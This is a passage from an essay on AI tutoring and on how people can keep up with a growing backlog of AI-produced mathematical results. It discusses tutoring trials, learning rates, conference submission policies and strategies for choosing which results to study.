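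A week later, the student takes a short test without the tutor. It includes two questions that weren't in the lesson. The first is why the theorem fails for p = 9, even though 9² − 1 = 80 is divisible by 8. The second is whether p² − q² is divisible by 24 when p and q are both primes greater than 3. It is, because p² − q² is the difference between p² − 1 and q² − 1, which are both multiples of 24.

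Many learners won't return for such a test. In a trial of revision for English school science exams, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 SD, but 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the group without the tutor. A learner who does well in the lesson may also do badly a week later. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 pupils. AI help after a mistake made pupils more likely to get the next attempt right. Requiring three correct answers in a row got more pupils to that standard, but by itself did not raise their scores a week later. Combining the two gave the most promising results, but these were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the pupils had practised.

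### From school mathematics to new results

All the successful tutors relied on human work. The Turkish teachers supplied problems, solutions and common mistakes, and Kestin supplied feedback notes. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise its messages. When an AI system has just produced a proof that nobody understands, nobody can do any of this. Current models make far fewer mistakes than the GPT-4 chatbot in Turkey, but a learner studying such a proof would be much less likely to notice one.

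Some machine-produced results, such as a program, a chess engine or a trained model, can be run to check a student's answers without an answer key. The tutor can ask the student to predict what the result will do in a new case, then run it. Students whose predictions keep failing have a reason to doubt the tutor's explanation.

For a proof, the tutor can ask questions whose answers the student can check by hand. The Riemann proof depends on an upper bound that grows like x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. The tutor could ask which values of ε exclude a zero with real part 0.52. The student needs 9ε < 0.02, so ε must be below about 0.0022. Lean can help with some harder questions. If the student thinks a lemma would hold without one of its assumptions, the tutor can look for a formal proof of the stronger version. Finding one confirms the student's claim, but failing to find one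 doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

A curriculum is harder to replace. Lean files record which lemmas depend on which, but a good teacher often starts with an example or a special case, and a list of dependencies doesn't show which one to use. The tutor will also lack information about where people get stuck, particularly if a polished proof has lost what Tao calls its natural friction. Its first users could provide that information. If 14 of the first 20 stall at the same lemma, that lemma needs more hints. But the first users, who are best placed to teach others, would then get the worst lessons.

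The practice of asking learners for an attempt first also has to change. Few people could make a useful start on the central estimate of the Riemann proof in an afternoon. The tutor would have to explain the main idea and leave the learner smaller pieces to work out, such as a special case or the reason for one assumption. Deciding where to divide the argument takes a good understanding of it, which perhaps no person has yet.

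Getting learners to do the hard part themselves may be easier than it is in schools, because someone who chooses to study a new proof is usually skilled and motivated, much like the keen student Oreopoulos had in mind. But professionals also have deadlines and may let the AI do the work, as some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did.

No trial seems to have tested an AI tutor on a result that a machine had just produced. Contractor and Reyes came closest among the tutoring experiments because their topic was new to the students, but other people already understood it. The grandmasters in Schut's study and the players in Brinkmann's learned ideas that machines had found, but they learned from examples, without a tutor.

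Researchers could start with Brinkmann's game, which would be inexpensive to run. They could teach the machine's strategy of accepting early losses to one group through examples, to another through a written explanation, and to a third through a tutor that gives hints. A week later, everyone would play on new networks without help, and the game's scoring would measure their performance. Because learners of a new proof would have no expert to correct the tutor, the researchers should also have the tutor give some learners a wrong rule and record how many discover the error.

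## Deciding what people should learn when machines produce results faster

Even an excellent tutor teaches one result at a time, and machines now produce results much faster than anyone can study them. How quickly people fall behind depends on how long a result takes to learn and how many people can learn it.

### How fast people learn

In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of reading and put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, someone could read the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in under five hours, assuming 400 words a page. Understanding it would take much longer, since a mathematician can easily spend a day on one difficult page.

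According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks as different as typing, perception and memory, and found that people do all of them at roughly 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

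The estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. Critics such as the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that it leaves out most of what the brain does, including the fast, unconscious control of the body. Both sides may be right, because they are counting different things. Neither count measures how long a result takes to learn. The one-line identity for sums of two squares contains so little information that a person could type it in seconds, but a student might need an hour to see where it comes from.

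Years of preparation are a better guide. A mathematician typically studies for about a decade after leaving school before proving anything new. In *The Burden of Knowledge* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation must study longer or specialise more narrowly. He found that the age at which American inventors received their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and that inventors were becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. In a related study, Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. Longer degrees and a tougher job market could explain some of the delay. But if Jones is right about specialisation, a shrinking share of mathematicians can follow any particular proof.

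### How fast machines produce results

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, 24 days later, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The release of 6 October covered 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

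*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000 to produce. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs 120 hours to understand one, learning it costs $12,000, or 12 to 120 times as much as producing it. The average leaves out some of the effort, though. The model solved only 372 of about 4,000 problems, and the most famous result in the release did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases.

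It is hard to say how fast output is growing. The ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which appeared on 1 August, were a selection, so the rise from 10 to 372 in two months exaggerates the growth. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) cites a broader measure from the preprint server arXiv, where the share of mathematics papers disclosing a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% by 20 August. Part of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose.

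### The backlog

The number of results waiting for someone to understand them changes in a simple way:

new backlog = old backlog + (arrivals per year − completions per year) × years

completions per year = expert hours available per year ÷ hours per result

If each of the 372 families takes one expert 120 hours, or three working weeks, learning them all takes 44,640 hours, about 25 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. If AI explanations cut the time in half, about 12 person-years remain. Both the 120 hours and the halving are assumptions, since nobody has measured how long these proofs take to learn or how much AI shortens the work. The time could range from an afternoon for a short counterexample to many months for a 199-page proof. The calculation also assumes that only one person learns each family, and a field would want several.

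The 25 person-years of work can't be spread evenly across the profession. If there are 40,000 research mathematicians in the world, each would have to contribute just over an hour, but an hour from a topologist is no use for a proof about circuits. For many of the families, perhaps a few dozen people could start reading without months of preparation, and they have their own research to do.

If 25 full-time experts together covered every field, they would finish about 375 families a year, just enough to keep up with one release the size of October's each year. If a release of that size came every quarter, 1,488 families would arrive each year and the backlog would grow by 1,113. Halving the hours spent on each family would double completions to 750, but the backlog would still grow by 738 a year.

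Steady growth in output makes things much worse. In the table below, the number of new results doubles every year, and the experts work only on that year's results.

| Year | New families | Share learned at 120 hours each | Share learned at 60 hours each | Hours each that would keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372 | 100% | 100% | 121 |
| 2 | 744 | 50% | 100% | 60 |
| 3 | 1,488 | 25% | 50% | 30 |
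| 4 | 2,976 | 13% | 25% | 15 |
| 5 | 5,952 | 6% | 13% | 8 |

Halving learning time delays the decline by exactly one year. A single improvement by a factor of k delays it by log₂ k doublings of output, so learning ten times as fast would delay it by only about 3.3 years. Doubling the number of experts also delays it by one year, but training them takes ten years. When output keeps rising, how quickly learning time keeps falling matters more than the size of any one cut.

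The time it takes to learn each result can't fall forever if people study them one by one. Just finding out what a theorem says might take 15 minutes. At that speed, the 25 experts could get through 180,000 families a year, but at this rate of growth more than that would arrive in the tenth year.

People can get around this limit by learning ideas that cover many results. A student who understands the Gaussian integer proof about sums of two squares can apply the same idea to numbers of the form a² + 2b². If an idea takes 120 hours to learn and covers 16 families, that is 7.5 hours per family, which is just fast enough for year five.

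### Signs of strain

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

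Most of these hypotheses are presumably waiting for laboratory time, so the survey is only indirect evidence about understanding. It also doesn't measure how much the backlogs grew, and a longer backlog does no harm if the added hypotheses weren't worth testing. The scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

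Scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

Cosme Llópez describes the same problem on a very small scale. AI agents took a couple of nights to translate into Lean part of a research paper and the whole of a bachelor's thesis that Cosme Llópez had supervised. When the proposal came out, neither Cosme Llópez nor the student had checked the translations in detail.

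Theoretical computer scientists have to choose which papers to hear about at conferences. In each of the two years before 2027, STOC received about 800 submissions. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or many more if it made no new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665. If three of the 99 committee members looked at each paper, each member would have about 50 to look at.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* observes that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them, and then can't answer questions about their own papers. The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, published all submissions with the authors' names, and required a video for each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20 to 30 minute talk by a human author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides. A paper without a video counts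 as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

The limit may have kept the total down somewhat, but it can't stop more people from submitting. Requiring a video seems the better idea, because at least one person has then had to explain each paper, so new papers don't add to the backlog. The videos also take little time to watch. At 25 minutes each, all 1,665 come to about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, although reviewers don't have to watch any. But like any rehearsed talk, a good video is weak evidence of understanding.

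AI can also help reviewers, and STOC allows them to use it. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects it to make reviews faster and better. That would shorten the wait for publication, but results would be understood sooner only if the reviewers still learned what was in the papers.

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will award the money through proposals, to support workshops, conferences and other activities. At $100 an hour, the entire sum would buy 150,000 hours of experts' time, enough for 1,250 families at 120 hours each. That is more than three times the number of families in the October release.

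The real number will be much smaller, because the $15 million includes computing and access to AI tools, and workshops have other costs. Still, for a single release, money is probably less scarce than qualified people with time. With a release every quarter, both would run out. Some mathematicians also resent being given the work. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

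### Four ways to choose

If people can learn only some of the results, they need a way to choose which ones. Leech and colleagues already do this informally by rating the October results on significance, originality, practical use and whether they make further work possible.

One option is to learn the ideas that many other results use. Learning an idea that appears in twenty later proofs helps a reader understand all twenty, and a program can count the uses in Lean files. Four other manuscripts in the October release cite its most famous result, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Errors in widely used results also affect more work. When OpenAI found a sign mistake in one manuscript, it had to withdraw two others that depended on it.

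But reuse is hard to predict, and counting it can mislead. The same model wrote all the October manuscripts, so a lemma may appear in many of them more because the model tends to use it than because it is valuable to people. Counting also ranks work in crowded fields, where people quickly start using any tool, above a strange new idea that nobody knows how to use yet.

Another option is to learn first whatever would do the most harm if it were wrong. One can estimate the value of understanding a result as

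chance of an error × harm it would do × chance that someone who understood the result would notice

Suppose the code for the shop's new discount has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would cost £10,000, and an owner who understood the code would catch half of such mistakes. Understanding it is then worth 0.05 × £10,000 × 0.5 = £250, which easily justifies an hour or two of reading. For software that sets drug doses, the same calculation would justify weeks of reading. A theorem that Lean has checked and nobody uses outside mathematics would be among the lowest priorities.

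This is the most defensible rule for a hospital or a bank, but it would be a poor one for a science. Nearly all the effort would go into checking, leaving little for ideas that people study because they are beautiful or surprising. The rule also depends on people knowing in advance where the harm will come from. Number theorists worked for centuries with hardly any practical applications in view, until cryptographers in the 1970s used prime numbers to build codes that now protect online payments.

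A third approach is to learn the ideas that replace the largest number of separate facts. By the arithmetic above, this is the only approach that can keep pace with fast-growing output. It also suits human memory, because a student who knows why a formula holds can rebuild it after forgetting the details.

But somebody has to find these ideas, usually by working through many of the results they would replace. Xie's AI-assisted search of 38 October families found reusable devices but no theory that reorganised a field. Compression also loses exceptions. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 families. A counterexample may explain nothing else but still save people from years of trying to prove something false. Some subjects, probably including much of biology, may not compress well.

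The last option is to learn a result only when a task requires it. A developer who never touches the delivery rules doesn't have to study them, and one who does can ask an AI tutor at any hour. Waiting also helps because explanations improve and results go out of date. For example, about six weeks after the 7/8 theorem was released, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis implied it. The theorem's method may still be worth learning, but it would now be sensible to ask an expert before spending months on it.

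On-demand learning fails when people don't know what to ask. A mathematician won't look up a theorem they have never heard of. Gowers could not have asked at eleven for the difference sequences that helped him years later, because he had no use for them yet. On-demand learning can supply the last few hours of preparation for a task but not the decade before that, so a doctor can't begin studying physiology when the patient arrives. If everyone waits to learn a subject until they need it, nobody will notice when the AI tutor is wrong.

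These rules suit different people. People responsible for a program or a treatment should probably start with the consequences of error. A research field is better off putting its shared effort into compression and reuse, and indexing everything else so that people can find it on demand. It could also leave some members free to follow their curiosity, because all four rules would probably miss a few of the best ideas.

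### Whether people can keep up

Optimists can point to a long history of mathematicians simplifying their subject. In the 1680s only a handful of people could do calculus, and teenagers now learn it at school because later mathematicians found better notation and simpler arguments. AI could speed this up. Sernau's group needed only five days to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AI systems keep finding general ideas and also teach them well, people might understand more mathematics in 2036 than they do now, even if they read only a tiny share of the proofs.

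Pessimists reply that compression has been slow, and that until recently people also produced the results at a human pace. Cosme Llópez writes that translating proofs into Lean has become a matter of paying for computing, while understanding what they prove has not become easier at the same rate. A shorter formal proof is not necessarily easier to understand, as the compact edition of the Riemann proof showed. Logicians have also shown that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, because no computable formula can limit the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of its statement. Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about are like this.

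The two sides partly measure different things. If output keeps doubling and the number of experts doesn't, the share of results that anyone has studied will almost certainly shrink. But people could still understand the same share of the important ideas if the number of those ideas grows much more slowly than the number of results. The history of mathematics gives some reason to expect this slower growth, though machines may find many useful ideas that have nothing in common.

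Neither view treats how fast results arrive as something people can change, although companies choose what to release and when. OpenAI has moved a little in this direction. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study three new results. The company could go further and hold back each result until someone outside can explain it. That would keep the backlog near zero, but other mathematicians would have to wait for results they could use, and a rival might publish first. Under such a rule, the 7/8 theorem might still have been unreleased when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out.
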